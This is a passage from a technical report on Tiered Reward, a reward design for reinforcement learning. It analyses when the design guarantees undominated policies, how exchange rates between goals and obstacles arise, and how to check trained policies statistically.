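Here E means the average over runs, and an outcome that a run never reaches counts as zero. If the mission is cancelled with probability 1 − γ at each step, then γᵗ is the chance that it is still going at step t, and E[γ^(goal time)] is the chance that the agent reaches a goal before the cancellation. This is the policy's goal score, and the matching number for obstacles is its obstacle score.

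The formula compares every outcome with wandering forever, which is worth −0.9/0.1 = −9 under reward B. Reaching the goal is worth 9 more than that, and falling into the lava is worth 8 more. The agent therefore gains by ending the run quickly, and ending it in the lava is almost as good as reaching the goal. If moves never slipped, the agent would walk into the lava whenever it was at least two steps closer than the goal, since 8 is more than 9 × 0.9² = 7.29.

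The opposite mistake is to set the background reward too high. With −1 for lava, 0.2 for background and 1 for the goal, wandering forever is worth 2, which is 1 more than reaching the goal. The agent therefore does best by never ending the run, which "always left" achieves. The safe route along the wall dominates "always left", so every reward with this defect leads to a dominated policy in the grid.

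Most possible rewards have one of these two mistakes. If we draw three numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and assign them in increasing order to lava, background and goal, only about 8% of draws make both gaps positive when γ = 0.9. The background is too harsh in about 46% of draws and too generous in the other 46%.

### The three-tier condition

Both mistakes disappear if a and b are positive, which means

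r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

Zhou and colleagues call a reward that meets this condition a *Tiered Reward*. They give a stricter rule for tasks with more than three levels. They prove that under a Tiered Reward, the policy with the highest expected return is undominated.

G meets the condition because a background reward of 0 makes c equal to 0. R only just fails it because its c is −1, which equals the lava reward. This makes b equal to 0, so lava is no worse than endless wandering. R happens to lead to an undominated policy in this grid, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

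If the background reward is 0, any negative obstacle reward and positive goal reward will work, including the usual −1 and +1. If the designer keeps those values but adds a reward or penalty for each step, that background reward has to stay between −0.1 and 0.1 when γ is 0.9, and between −0.01 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

The proof compares two policies using their curves Gₜ and Oₜ, the probabilities of having reached a goal and of having hit an obstacle by step t.

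1. The chance of first reaching a goal at exactly step t is Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁. The goal score is therefore the sum of γᵗ(Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁) over all steps.
2. Each Gₜ appears twice in that sum, once multiplied by γᵗ and once by −γᵗ⁺¹. Collecting these terms shows that the goal score equals (1 − γ) times the sum of γᵗGₜ.
3. The same steps work for obstacles, so value = c + (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ(aGₜ − bOₜ).
4. Suppose policy X dominates policy Y. At every step, X has at least as high a Gₜ and at most as high an Oₜ, and at some step one of these differences is strict. Since a and b are positive, every term of the sum is at least as large for X as for Y, and one is larger. So X has the higher value.
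5. The policy with the highest value is therefore undominated.

In the theorem, Zhou and colleagues claim only that a Tiered Reward picks an undominated policy, but step 4 holds for any two policies. Policies with identical curves also have identical values. A Tiered Reward therefore *respects* the goal–obstacle order, in the sense of the previous section.

The argument also shows that a finite problem has an undominated policy even when random actions are allowed. The finiteness argument for undominated policies covered only policies that pick one fixed action per state. With random actions allowed, some policy in a finite problem still maximizes the expected return, and under a Tiered Reward that policy is undominated.

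Zhou and colleagues prove the same result by contradiction. They suppose that some policy dominates the best one, show that a goal run is worth less the later it ends and an obstacle run is worth more, and rearrange the sum as in step 2. Their formula for the value leaves out runs that never end. With a background reward of −0.1 and γ of 0.9, it gives waiting a value of 0, although waiting earns −1. Their rearrangement also omits a term for the difference between the two policies' eventual chances of ending. The two omissions cancel exactly, so the theorem still holds, but anyone who programs the printed formula will overrate waiting whenever the background reward is negative.

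No weaker condition would make the guarantee hold in every environment. If a is zero or negative, the guarantee fails in a room where the agent can only step onto the goal or wait, because stepping dominates waiting but has no higher value. If b is zero or negative, it fails in the same way in a room where the agent can only step into a hole or wait.

### End states that pay once or at every step

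All of this assumes that end states pay once. The definition of a Tiered Reward attaches rewards to states and makes the end states absorbing, so a reader could equally well suppose that an agent sitting on the goal collects the goal reward at every step forever. In that case, entering the goal is worth r_goal/(1 − γ), and the gaps become

a = (r_goal − r_background)/(1 − γ) and b = (r_background − r_obstacle)/(1 − γ)

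Both are positive exactly when the obstacle reward is below the background reward, which is below the goal reward. The obvious ordering is then enough, and even B leads to an undominated policy. The 90.5% result shows that Zhou and colleagues did not give the reward at every step in the grid, because if they had, none of the 1,000 reward functions could have failed.

Most training software ends the episode when the agent enters an end state, which is equivalent to giving zero reward from then on. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two biases this convention has caused in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward by trying to make its behavior indistinguishable from an expert's. If every step gives a positive reward, the agent tends to avoid ending the episode, and if every step gives a negative one,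 it tends to end the episode as soon as possible. In goal–obstacle tasks, these are the cases where a is negative and where b is negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a separate reward for the state after the end. If the final step earns r and every later step earns r′, the return from the final step is r + γr′/(1 − γ). If r′ = r, this simplifies to r/(1 − γ), as in the formulas above. The method marks all end states the same way, so it learns one reward for whatever comes after the end. The 2020 paper argues that this can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. Goal–obstacle tasks are of this kind and need separate rewards for goals and obstacles.

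A designer who copies three reward values from someone else's work should therefore check whether end states give their reward once or at every step. R, for example, has gaps of 2 and 0 in the first case, but 11 and 9 in the second. If the reward is given once, falling into the lava is no worse than wandering forever. If it is given at every step, avoiding the lava is almost as important as reaching the goal.

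### The exchange rate

Adding a constant to every policy's value, or multiplying all the values by the same positive number, leaves the ranking unchanged. So once γ is fixed, a Tiered Reward ranks policies by

goal score − (b/a) × obstacle score

The ratio b/a sets the trade-off between avoiding obstacles and reaching goals. The designer chooses three numbers, but only this ratio affects which policy is best. With γ = 0.9, for example, the rewards (−1, 0, +1) for obstacle, background and goal rank every policy exactly as (−2, −0.1, 0) do. A background reward of −0.1 at every step has a discounted total of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, which is 1 above the obstacle reward and 1 below the goal reward, the same gaps as in the first set.

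The five policies from earlier show how much this ratio matters. The short path ends at step 2 with a 10% chance of an obstacle, the middle path at step 4 with 7%, and the long path at step 6 with 3%. The careless path is the dominated one. The table gives their scores for γ = 0.9 and their values when the background reward is −0.1 and the goal reward is 0. With these rewards, c = −1 and a = 1, so obstacle rewards of −2, −11 and −51 give exchange rates of 1, 10 and 50.

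| Policy | Goal score | Obstacle score | Value, obstacle −2 | Value, obstacle −11 | Value, obstacle −51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.729 | 0.081 | **−0.352** | −1.081 | −4.321 |
| Middle | 0.610 | 0.046 | −0.436 | −0.849 | −2.686 |
| Long | 0.515 | 0.016 | −0.500 | **−0.644** | −1.282 |
| Careless | 0.558 | 0.122 | −0.564 | −1.657 | −6.517 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | **−1** |

All three rewards are Tiered Rewards, so their optimal policies are undominated, but each reward has a different optimal policy. The short path is better than the long one when its advantage in goal score outweighs its extra obstacle score, which is true for exchange rates below 0.2135/0.0651 ≈ 3.28. The long path is then best until the rate reaches 0.97/0.03 ≈ 32.3, above which it is best for the robot to stay where it is.

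So the designer still has to choose an exchange rate. The partial order and the theorem together only ensure that her choice can't lead to a dominated policy.

She can also change the exchange rate by accident. Suppose she starts with −5 for obstacles, 0 for background and +1 for goals. The exchange rate is 5, and the robot takes the long path. She then finds the robot slow in training and adds a step penalty of 0.1. Now c is −1, a is 2 and b is 4, so the exchange rate is 2 and the robot switches to the short path. She meant the penalty to affect speed, but it has raised the risk of hitting an obstacle from 3% to 10%. If she later raises γ to 0.99 so that the robot gives more weight to later rewards, c falls to −10, which is below the obstacle reward. The reward then no longer meets the condition, and hitting an obstacle becomes better than wandering.

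It is safer for the designer to choose the exchange rate first and work back to the rewards. As with the continuity axiom, she can fix the rate by naming the chance of success at which sending the robot is exactly as good as leaving it parked. If she names 97%, and success and failure would come at about the same time, the exchange rate is 0.97/0.03 ≈ 32.3. She then picks γ, a background reward and a goal reward, and sets the obstacle reward to c − 32.3a.

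Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used the same comparison to check other researchers' published rewards for training self-driving cars. They considered three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one where the car stays parked. For each reward, they looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Without discounting, the exchange rate is then p/(1 − p).

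Of the nine rewards that they could evaluate, seven ranked the crash *above* staying parked. That is the failure of reward B again, with a negative b. The other two got the order right but tolerated a lot of risk. Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometers per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious would prefer driving to staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

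These researchers may have had a reason to set low collision penalties. If the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn not to drive, and it may never improve. Likewise, if the best route the robot has found so far is the short path, any exchange rate above 9 makes waiting look better, and the robot may stop exploring before it finds the long path. Knox and colleagues answer that the right weight on collisions shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting training from a better policy, or starting with a low collision weight and gradually raising it to its true value. Either seems better than keeping the penalty low, since a final reward with a low exchange rate will keep favoring risky driving however skilled the agent becomes.

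### An undominated policy that never wins

The middle path doesn't win in any column of the table, and no other obstacle reward would make it win. It beats the short path only if the exchange rate is above 3.39, and it beats the long path only if the rate is below 3.16, so it never beats both. With γ = 0.9, no Tiered Reward makes the middle path optimal, although no policy dominates it.

The reason is that a robot could pick between the short and long paths at random. If it took the short path 45% of the time, its goal score would be 0.612 and its obstacle score 0.045, both slightly better than the middle path's 0.610 and 0.046. So at any exchange rate between the two scores, the short path, the long path, or both must do better than the middle path. Any weighted sum of objectives can miss policies in this way. But the random choice does not dominate the middle path under the goal–obstacle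 rule, because it has only a 40.5% chance of reaching the goal by step 4, compared with 93% for the middle path. The scores don't show this difference because each combines all the steps into one number.

Changing γ can make the middle path win. With γ = 0.837 and an exchange rate of 5, the goal score minus five times the obstacle score is 0.285 for the middle path, 0.282 for the long path and 0.280 for the short path. At this exchange rate, the middle path wins only for γ between about 0.830 and 0.841. If γ is above about 0.866, it doesn't win at any exchange rate.

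A designer with a delivery due at step 4 has good reason to want the middle path. To get it, she would have to search for such a window, which requires knowing the paths' probabilities. For her, the theorem's guarantee is sound but incomplete, since her reward may be unable to select the best policy.

### What all Tiered Rewards agree on

If one policy dominates another, every Tiered Reward ranks it higher. But a policy can also rank higher than another under every Tiered Reward without dominating it. A designer therefore can't recover the partial order by trying many Tiered Rewards and noting which rankings never change, because those rankings would include some that the order doesn't contain.

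With γ fixed, all the rewards rank two policies the same way if one is at least as good as the other on both the goal score and the obstacle score, and better on at least one. This compares two numbers per policy, whereas the goal–obstacle rule compares two numbers at every step. The long and careless paths are incomparable under the rule. At γ = 0.9, their ranking under the rewards depends on the exchange rate, and the careless path wins below 0.40. But if γ is above about 0.936, the long path is better on both scores, so it wins at every exchange rate. A designer who chooses such a γ therefore settles a comparison that the rule leaves open.

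Requiring agreement at every γ still isn't enough. Recall the steady policy, which always reaches the goal at step 2, and the gamble, which reaches it at step 1 or step 3 with equal chances. The rule leaves them unranked, but the gamble's goal score exceeds the steady policy's by

(γ + γ³)/2 − γ² = γ(1 − γ)²/2

which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. All Tiered Rewards therefore prefer the gamble. If these are the only two policies available, no Tiered Reward will ever choose the steady one, even for a designer with a strict deadline at step 2.

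Many people would prefer the steady policy. In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) studied choices in which the prize is fixed but the date is random. The standard model discounts the prize's value for delay and takes the average, which implies that people should prefer a random date to a certain one with the same average delay. In an experiment with real payments, almost all subjects violated this prediction. A designer who also prefers a predictable date can't express that preference by adjusting the three rewards or γ.

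Economists have found the same gap between the two tests when comparing investments. Foster and Mitra (2003), in *Ranking Investment Projects*, asked when one project has a higher present value than another at every discount rate. A project does if the running total of its returns is never behind the other's and is ahead at least once, but this condition isn't necessary. In one of their examples, the yearly differences between two projects are 2, −5, 5 and −2. The running total of these differences falls to −3 in the second year, but the first project still has the higher present value at every positive discount rate.

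The weaker test for arrival times is called the *Laplace transform order*. *A note about Domination and monotonicity in disordered systems* (2016) defines it and contrasts it with the usual stochastic order, also called first-order stochastic dominance.

To recover the full rule, we have to allow more kinds of impatience. Foster and Mitra prove that if the discount rate may differ from one period to the next, the condition on running totals becomes necessary as well as sufficient. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, proves a similar result for any weights that never increase with time. In the proof, if one sequence's running total is behind another's at some step, a person with a hard deadline at that step prefers the sequence that is ahead. A fixed γ can't express a hard deadline, because it reduces the value of a goal by the same percentage at every step.

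### Using the same reward in another building

Zhou and colleagues describe Tiered Reward as environment-independent. In the 2024 version of their paper, they explain that the designer needs to know the environment to sort its states into tiers, but can keep the same reward values for the tiers across environments. The proof supports this claim because it uses only the three rewards and γ. A designer can therefore fix these values before she has seen the building and be sure that the best policy there will be undominated.

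The guarantee holds in every environment, but the policy that the reward selects depends on the environment. Suppose the designer uses −5, 0 and +1 with γ = 0.9, so the robot takes the long path. In a second building, every route has the same risks as before but takes twice as many steps. The goal score minus five times the obstacle score is 0.262 for the short path, 0.250 for the middle path and 0.232 for the long path. The robot therefore takes the short path, which raises its risk of hitting an obstacle from 3% to 10%.

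Some dependence on the building is reasonable, because the best route depends on which routes exist, but here only the number of steps has changed and the risks are the same. The same switch would happen in the *original* building if an engineer made the robot choose its actions twice as often. She could correct for that by replacing γ with its square root, about 0.949, so that the same stretch of time gets the same discount. If the background reward isn't 0, she must also adjust it to keep c the same. If the building really is larger, she has to decide whether a longer journey justifies more risk, and the theorem doesn't cover that decision.

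Littman, Topcu and colleagues argued in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) that reward values often need to change when the environment does. In their example, the agent should maximize its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state. One action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other usually leads to the goal without entering a bad state, but with probability p the agent slips into a different bad state and stays there forever. The second action is always the right one, because the first always enters a bad state.

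Suppose γ is 0.8, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r. After discounting, the penalty is 0.8r for passing through the bad state and 0.8r/(1 − 0.8) = 4r for being stuck there. With p = 0.1, the expected penalty from slipping is 0.4r, and any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. With p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.2r, more than the 0.8r for passing through. Raising r then makes the right action even worse by comparison, so no penalty makes the agent choose correctly.

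Tiered Reward avoids this problem by assuming that the first bad state ends the run and that its penalty applies only once. Under that assumption, the right action dominates the wrong one for every p below 1, and every Tiered Reward ranks it higher. Littman and colleagues get the same effect with a small memory that records whether the agent has already entered a bad state. The designer writes the task as a logical formula, "avoid bad states until the goal", with a constant chance at each step that time runs out. Entering a bad state and running out of time both count as failure, which sets what this report calls the exchange rate to 0, the same as for reward R in the grid. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a rate. Among the five policies, the formula would select the short path.

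The assumption that obstacles end the run doesn't suit every task. The 2022 version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues describes a ten-by-ten grid with puddles that the agent can walk out of. The designer wants the agent to go around them. With a penalty of 1 per step and nothing at the goal, a puddle penalty of 70 makes the agent stay in a corner, and a penalty of 35 makes it cross the first strip of puddles before continuing on dry land. With no puddle penalty, it heads straight for the goal. They report that if moves succeed less than 87% of the time, no reward based only on the state makes the agent take the dry route. The designer could make the three-tier theorem apply by ending each run at the first puddle, but the agent would then get no credit for reaching the goal after stepping in a puddle.

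## Adding tiers, training the agent and checking the result

A three-tier reward is the same in all background states. If a robot has to find a key and unlock a door before it can reach the goal, finding the key doesn't change its reward, so it may wander for a long time before it first reaches the goal by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the designer add tiers, for example by placing the states where the robot has the key above those where it doesn't. The extra tiers can speed up learning, but they weaken the guarantee.

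### The rule and the recipe

Number the tiers from 1, the worst, to k, the goal tier, and let rᵢ be the reward for a step in tier i. With more than three tiers, a Tiered Reward must satisfy

rᵢ < rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ) for every tier below the top, and rₖ ≤ 0

Only the goal tier has to be absorbing. Staying in tier i + 1 forever gives a return of rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ), so under this rule a single step in any tier lowers the return by more than staying in the next tier up forever.

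No reward is positive, partly because penalties encourage exploration. If the agent initially estimates the value of every action as 0, each action it tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

Many rewards satisfy the rule. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues use a simple recipe. The top tier pays 0, and each lower tier pays the next tier's reward divided by 1 − γ, minus a small constant δ:

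rₖ = 0 and rᵢ = rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ) − δ

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the tier below the goal has a reward of −0.1, the next one has a reward of −0.1/0.1 − 0.1 = −1.1, and so on. The table gives the rewards for six tiers.

| Tier | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −10.1 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −11.1 | −42.1 | −1,010.1 |
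| 2 | −1.5 | −111.1 | −842.1 | −101,010.1 |
| 1 (worst) | −3.1 | −1,111.1 | −16,842.1 | −10,101,010.1 |

The size of δ doesn't affect which policy is best, because doubling δ doubles every reward. Once the designer has sorted the states into tiers, γ alone determines the trade-offs.

### The exchange rate hidden in the recipe

With three tiers, the recipe gives 0 for the goal, −δ for the background and −δ/(1 − γ) − δ for an obstacle. The exchange rate b/a then depends on whether an obstacle pays once or at every step:

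- If it pays once, a = δ/(1 − γ) and b = δ, so the exchange rate is 1 − γ.
- If it pays at every step, a = δ/(1 − γ) and b = δ/(1 − γ)², so the exchange rate is 1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, these rates are 0.1 and 10. In the running example, the short path is best when the rate is 0.1, and the long path is best when it is 10. The same three rewards can therefore lead to a 10% or a 3% risk of hitting an obstacle, depending on how the software ends a run.

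Raising γ pushes the two rates further apart.

| γ | Rate if obstacles pay once | Best policy | Rate if obstacles pay every step | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | short | 10 | long |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | short | 20 | long |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | long | 100 | waiting |

When obstacles give their reward at every step, the robot does not move once γ exceeds about 0.969. When they give it only once, obstacles matter less as γ increases. At γ = 0.99 the robot still takes the long path, but only because that path has the best chance of reaching the goal and delay reduces its return very little.

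Teaching material from the University of Edinburgh distinguishes absorbing states from terminating states, which end the episode. Zhou and colleagues call their obstacles absorbing, but their proof of the three-tier theorem counts the obstacle reward only once. A later proof for many tiers counts it at every step. To count it at every step, a programmer can either keep the run going in the absorbing state or add the sum of all future rewards when the run ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* tried both methods in imitation learning and found the second much less stable.

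The rule sets no lower limit on the worst tier's reward, so a designer who wants a higher exchange rate than the recipe gives can lower that reward without changing the other tiers.

### Where the many-tier guarantee fails

Zhou and colleagues argue informally that the guarantee extends to more than three tiers. For an agent in tier i, they treat all higher tiers as goals and all lower tiers as obstacles, then apply the three-tier theorem. They conclude that the agent climbs to higher tiers as fast as possible without falling back.

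The three-tier theorem assumes that an agent's return doesn't depend on what it does after entering a goal or an obstacle. But an agent that enters an intermediate tier keeps acting, and its return depends on where it can go from there.

Suppose there are four tiers, with rewards of −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0 from worst to best, and γ = 0.9. The agent starts in tier 2. It can stay there forever, or it can step up to a tier-3 state that leads inevitably to the worst tier, where it remains. According to the ratchet argument, it should step up. Staying is worth −1.1/0.1 = −11. If the agent receives the worst tier's reward at every step it spends there, stepping up is worth −1.1 − 0.09 − 89.91 = −91.1, so it stays in tier 2. This is sensible, but the agent isn't climbing as fast as possible. If it receives the worst tier's reward only once, stepping up is worth −1.1 − 0.09 − 8.99 = −10.18, so it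 steps up and ends in the worst tier.

A dead end near the goal causes a more practical problem. Suppose the robot is in tier 3 and can reach the goal only by stepping back into tier 2 and then moving to the goal on the following step. Staying in the dead end forever has a return of −0.1/0.1 = −1. The detour has a return of −0.1 + 0.9 × (−1.1) = −1.09, so the robot stays. But under the goal–obstacle rule, the detour dominates this highest-return policy, because the detour is certain to reach the goal at step 2 and neither policy risks an obstacle.

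Any reward that satisfies the rule would keep the robot in the dead end, because the rule makes one step in a lower tier worse than an endless stay in the current one. A designer might accept this if she thought that even a moment without the key was worse than never reaching the goal, but she wouldn't if the tiers were only rough distances she had added to speed up learning.

If moves never slip, she can prevent the problem by making sure that every state has a route to the goal that never goes down a tier. Such a route is worth more than staying in the current tier forever, and staying is worth more than stepping down. The best policy therefore never steps down and never stops in an intermediate tier, so it reaches the goal. It may still take a longer route if that gets it out of a low tier sooner.

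### The visitation theorem

Zhou and colleagues also state a theorem for any number of tiers, about the probability that the agent has visited each tier by each step. It holds that no policy can visit the worst tier at most as much as the optimal policy does and every other tier at least as much. (The statement should also require a strict difference somewhere, because otherwise the optimal policy itself would be a counterexample.)

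The proof uses a different quantity, which counts a reward for every step the agent spends in a tier. It relies on the tier probabilities at each step adding up to 1, which is true for the probability of being in each tier but not for the probability of first entering it.

For first visits, the theorem is false. Take the four rewards above and suppose only two routes are available, both starting in tier 2:

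- The *early route* enters tier 3 at step 1, then returns to tier 2 and stays there forever. It is worth −10.1.
- The *late route* is still in tier 2 at step 1, then enters tier 3 and stays there forever. It is worth −2.9.

The late route is optimal, but the early route visits tier 3 sooner and matches it on every other tier.

The theorem holds for time spent in tiers. If another policy spent no more time than an optimal policy in the worst tier by every step, at least as much in every other tier, and differed somewhere, it would have moved time from the worst tier to tiers with higher rewards. Its return would then be higher than the optimal policy's, which is a contradiction. This proof assumes only that the worst tier has the lowest reward. The theorem would still hold if the reward ranked all the other tiers backwards, so it doesn't justify the wide spacing between tiers.

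Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they summarize it as visiting the worst tier as few times as possible and the others as often as possible. A robot that takes the short path hits an obstacle 10% of the time, although it could avoid obstacles entirely by waiting.

### Experiments on learning speed

Zhou and colleagues compare Tiered Reward with two alternatives. The *action penalty* is −1 for every step and +1 at the goal, and it uses no information about tiers. *Tier-based shaping* starts from the action penalty and adds a bonus for each move from state s to state s′:

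bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the tiered reward of a state. Andrew Ng and others introduced bonuses of this form in 1999. If Φ is 0 wherever a run ends, the bonuses cancel out over the run except for an amount that depends only on the start state, so they don't change which policy is best. Shaping therefore avoids the dead-end problem while using the same information about tiers.

The first test is the Flag Grid, in which the agent must collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. Moves succeed 80% of the time and are random otherwise. The number of flags collected determines the tier, which gives five tiers plus the goal. The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0.9, in 30 runs with different random seeds, and learned fastest with Tiered Reward.

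When the initial value estimates were 0, agents learned far more slowly with shaping than even with the action penalty. With the recipe's rewards, an agent that stays in the lowest tier gets a bonus of 0.1 × 1,111.1 = 111.1 and a penalty of 1 at every step. Whatever it tries first looks good, so it has no reason to explore. To make the comparison fairer, Zhou and colleagues repeated it with initial estimates of 100,000, which encourage exploration under all three rewards. Agents still learned fastest with Tiered Reward.

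They then varied the number of tiers in four small grid worlds, with 300 runs each:

- *Chain*: a line of 90 states, where the agent has to get from one end to the other and a failed move goes the wrong way.
- *Grid*: an empty nine-by-nine grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners.
- *Frozen Lake*: a slippery grid with holes, where only a third of moves go in the chosen direction.
- *Wall Grid*: a grid with lava and with walls that the agent has to go around.

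In Chain and Grid, the tiers follow the distance to the goal in horizontal plus vertical steps. In the other two environments, they follow a weighted sum of the distances to the goal and to the start. The more tiers there were, the sooner the agent first reached the goal. Tiered Reward was always faster than the action penalty and at least as fast as shaping, often much faster. The pattern was similar with RMAX, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and assumes that actions it has rarely tried give very high rewards.

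The time to the first arrival measures exploration. It doesn't show whether the final policy reaches the goal reliably, how often that policy falls into a hole or whether another policy dominates it.

The 2024 paper adds three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid environments, in which the agent sees images. EmptyGrid is an open room, FourRooms has four rooms connected by gaps in the walls, and DoorKey requires the agent to pick up a key and unlock a door. Each task had three tiers, based on distance to the goal in EmptyGrid and FourRooms and on completed subgoals in DoorKey. Zhou and colleagues trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method for training neural networks, in 30 runs per task. They scored every agent by MiniGrid's own reward, which is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken/steps allowed) for success.

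Agents learned fastest with Tiered Reward in all three tasks. In FourRooms, Tiered Reward trailed shaping at first but later overtook it, and results varied widely between runs for all three rewards.

These experiments are good evidence that tiers can speed up learning, but they don't test the order over policies. None of the MiniGrid tasks has a deadly obstacle, so the agent never has to trade risk against success. Nobody asked people whether they preferred the resulting behavior. The comparison also doesn't include evenly spaced tiers, such as −5, −4, −3, so the speed-up might come from sorting the states into levels rather than from the spacing that the rule requires.

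No independent tests of the rule seem to exist yet, although the name "tiered rewards" has become common. *SSL* (2026) uses it for scores grouped into a few levels when training AI agents. It reports that continuous scores gave 2.1 to 3.5 times as much variance in the training signal as tiered ones. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) uses the name for rewards given when a patient with a chronic disease reaches each of three treatment milestones. It estimates that this gives 5 to 10 times as many positive rewards per patient-year as rewarding only the last milestone. Neither paper spaces its reward levels by γ, so these results support intermediate rewards in general but not this rule.

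### When more tiers slow learning down

Zhou and colleagues also trained the MiniGrid agents with three, five, seven and nine tiers. In EmptyGrid, more tiers made learning faster and more stable. In DoorKey, agents with seven and nine tiers did about equally well, and both learned much faster than agents with three or five. In FourRooms, five tiers worked best, and performance fell steadily with seven and nine.

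They attribute the decline to numerical precision. Neural networks learn poorly from very large rewards, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which doesn't change the best policy. *D3DWA* (2026), which trains a network to adjust a robot's navigation, divides its rewards by 100 for the same reason. But the tiers in the recipe differ so much in size that rescaling squeezes the upper ones together:

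| Tier (of nine) | Rescaled reward, γ = 0.99 | Rescaled reward, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −10⁻¹⁴ | −0.004 |
| 7 | −10⁻¹² | −0.012 |
| 5 | −10⁻⁸ | −0.059 |
| 3 | −0.0001 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 0.99, tiers 3 to 9 are practically the same to a neural network. Cutting off large penalties instead would merge the lower tiers. For example, if the software replaced every reward below −1 with −1, tiers 1 to 4 of the six-tier example with γ = 0.9 would all give the same reward.

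The explanation may be right, but two details don't fit it. The tiny values Zhou and colleagues quote are for γ = 0.99, but they set γ to 0.5 in these experiments to reduce the problem. The rescaled rewards depend only on γ and the number of tiers, so they should have been the same in EmptyGrid, where more tiers helped.

Dead ends could also explain the difference. The tiers in FourRooms are based on distance to the goal ignoring walls, so an agent may have to move away from the goal to get through a gap. With narrower tiers, these detours more often take the agent down a tier, and the rule makes each step down worse than staying put forever. In EmptyGrid, the agent never has to move away from the goal. This explanation assumes that PPO used the same γ as the recipe. With a higher γ, a step down would be less bad relative to staying put. Measuring distance along the walkable route would show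 which explanation is right, because it removes the dead ends without changing the rescaled rewards.

### Checking a trained policy

Even a valid three-tier reward guarantees only that the policy with the highest return is undominated. Training rarely finds exactly that policy, and a policy with a slightly lower return may be dominated.

A small shortfall limits how much better a dominating policy can be, but mainly in the early steps. Suppose γ = 0.9, the gap a is 1, and the trained policy's value is 0.01 below the best possible. A dominating policy could then raise the chance of having reached the goal by at most 0.01/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9 percentage points, from step 10 onwards. From step 50 onwards there is no useful limit, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. A designer who cares about what happens after 50 steps should check the curves directly.

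To estimate them, she turns off learning and any extra exploration, runs the policy for n episodes from the same start, and records when and how each episode ends. The share of episodes that have reached the goal by step t is the estimate of Gₜ, and the share that have hit an obstacle is the estimate of Oₜ. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − α, the whole true curve lies within

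ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

of the estimated one. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses this band to analyze probabilistic models by simulation, and *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to derive a lower bound on a policy's average performance.

Suppose the designer wants to distinguish a 0.90 chance of success from a 0.93 chance. She needs bands of ±0.015, which at 95% confidence take ln(40)/(2 × 0.015²), or about 8,200, episodes per policy. Even then, the bands only just touch if the estimates are exactly 0.90 and 0.93. Comparing two policies involves four curves, so to have 95% confidence in all four bands together, she can set α to 0.0125 for each, which raises the number to about 11,300 episodes per policy.

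An ordinary confidence interval of the same width for a single step would take only about 1,500 episodes. But as *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, such an interval covers only one point on the curve. The designer needs the band because dominance depends on every step. When each run takes time on a real robot, she can use a tighter bound, such as the one *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) applies to robot policies. This bound improves most on the standard band when there are few runs.

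The formula also assumes that she fixes the number of episodes in advance. If she keeps adding episodes until the bands separate, she is more likely to be misled by chance. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) covers "anytime-valid" bands, which are meant for testers who add episodes this way.

It is often easy to show that two policies are incomparable. At step 2, the short path has a 0.90 chance of having reached the goal and a 0.10 chance of having hit an obstacle, while the middle path has zero chance of either. Bands of just under ±0.05, which require about 740 episodes per policy, are enough to show that the short path is ahead on the goal curve and the middle path is ahead on the obstacle curve.

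Dominance is harder to establish, because it also requires the better policy not to be even slightly worse at any step. The short path dominates the careless one, but all their curves are zero at steps 0 and 1, so the bands there will overlap however many episodes the designer runs. Unless she knows that neither path can end before step 2, she can conclude only that the short path is better at some steps and not worse by more than a small margin at the others. Chaining many such conclusions is risky, because the margins can add up.

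Rare accidents need a separate calculation, because estimating their probability to within ±0.001 takes about 1.8 million episodes. But if the policy hits no obstacle in 3,000 episodes, she can be 95% confident that its probability of hitting one during an episode is below 0.001.

### Searching for a policy that dominates

Comparing trained policies with each other can't show that any of them is undominated, because a policy that nobody has trained may dominate them all. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a linear program can search every policy at once.

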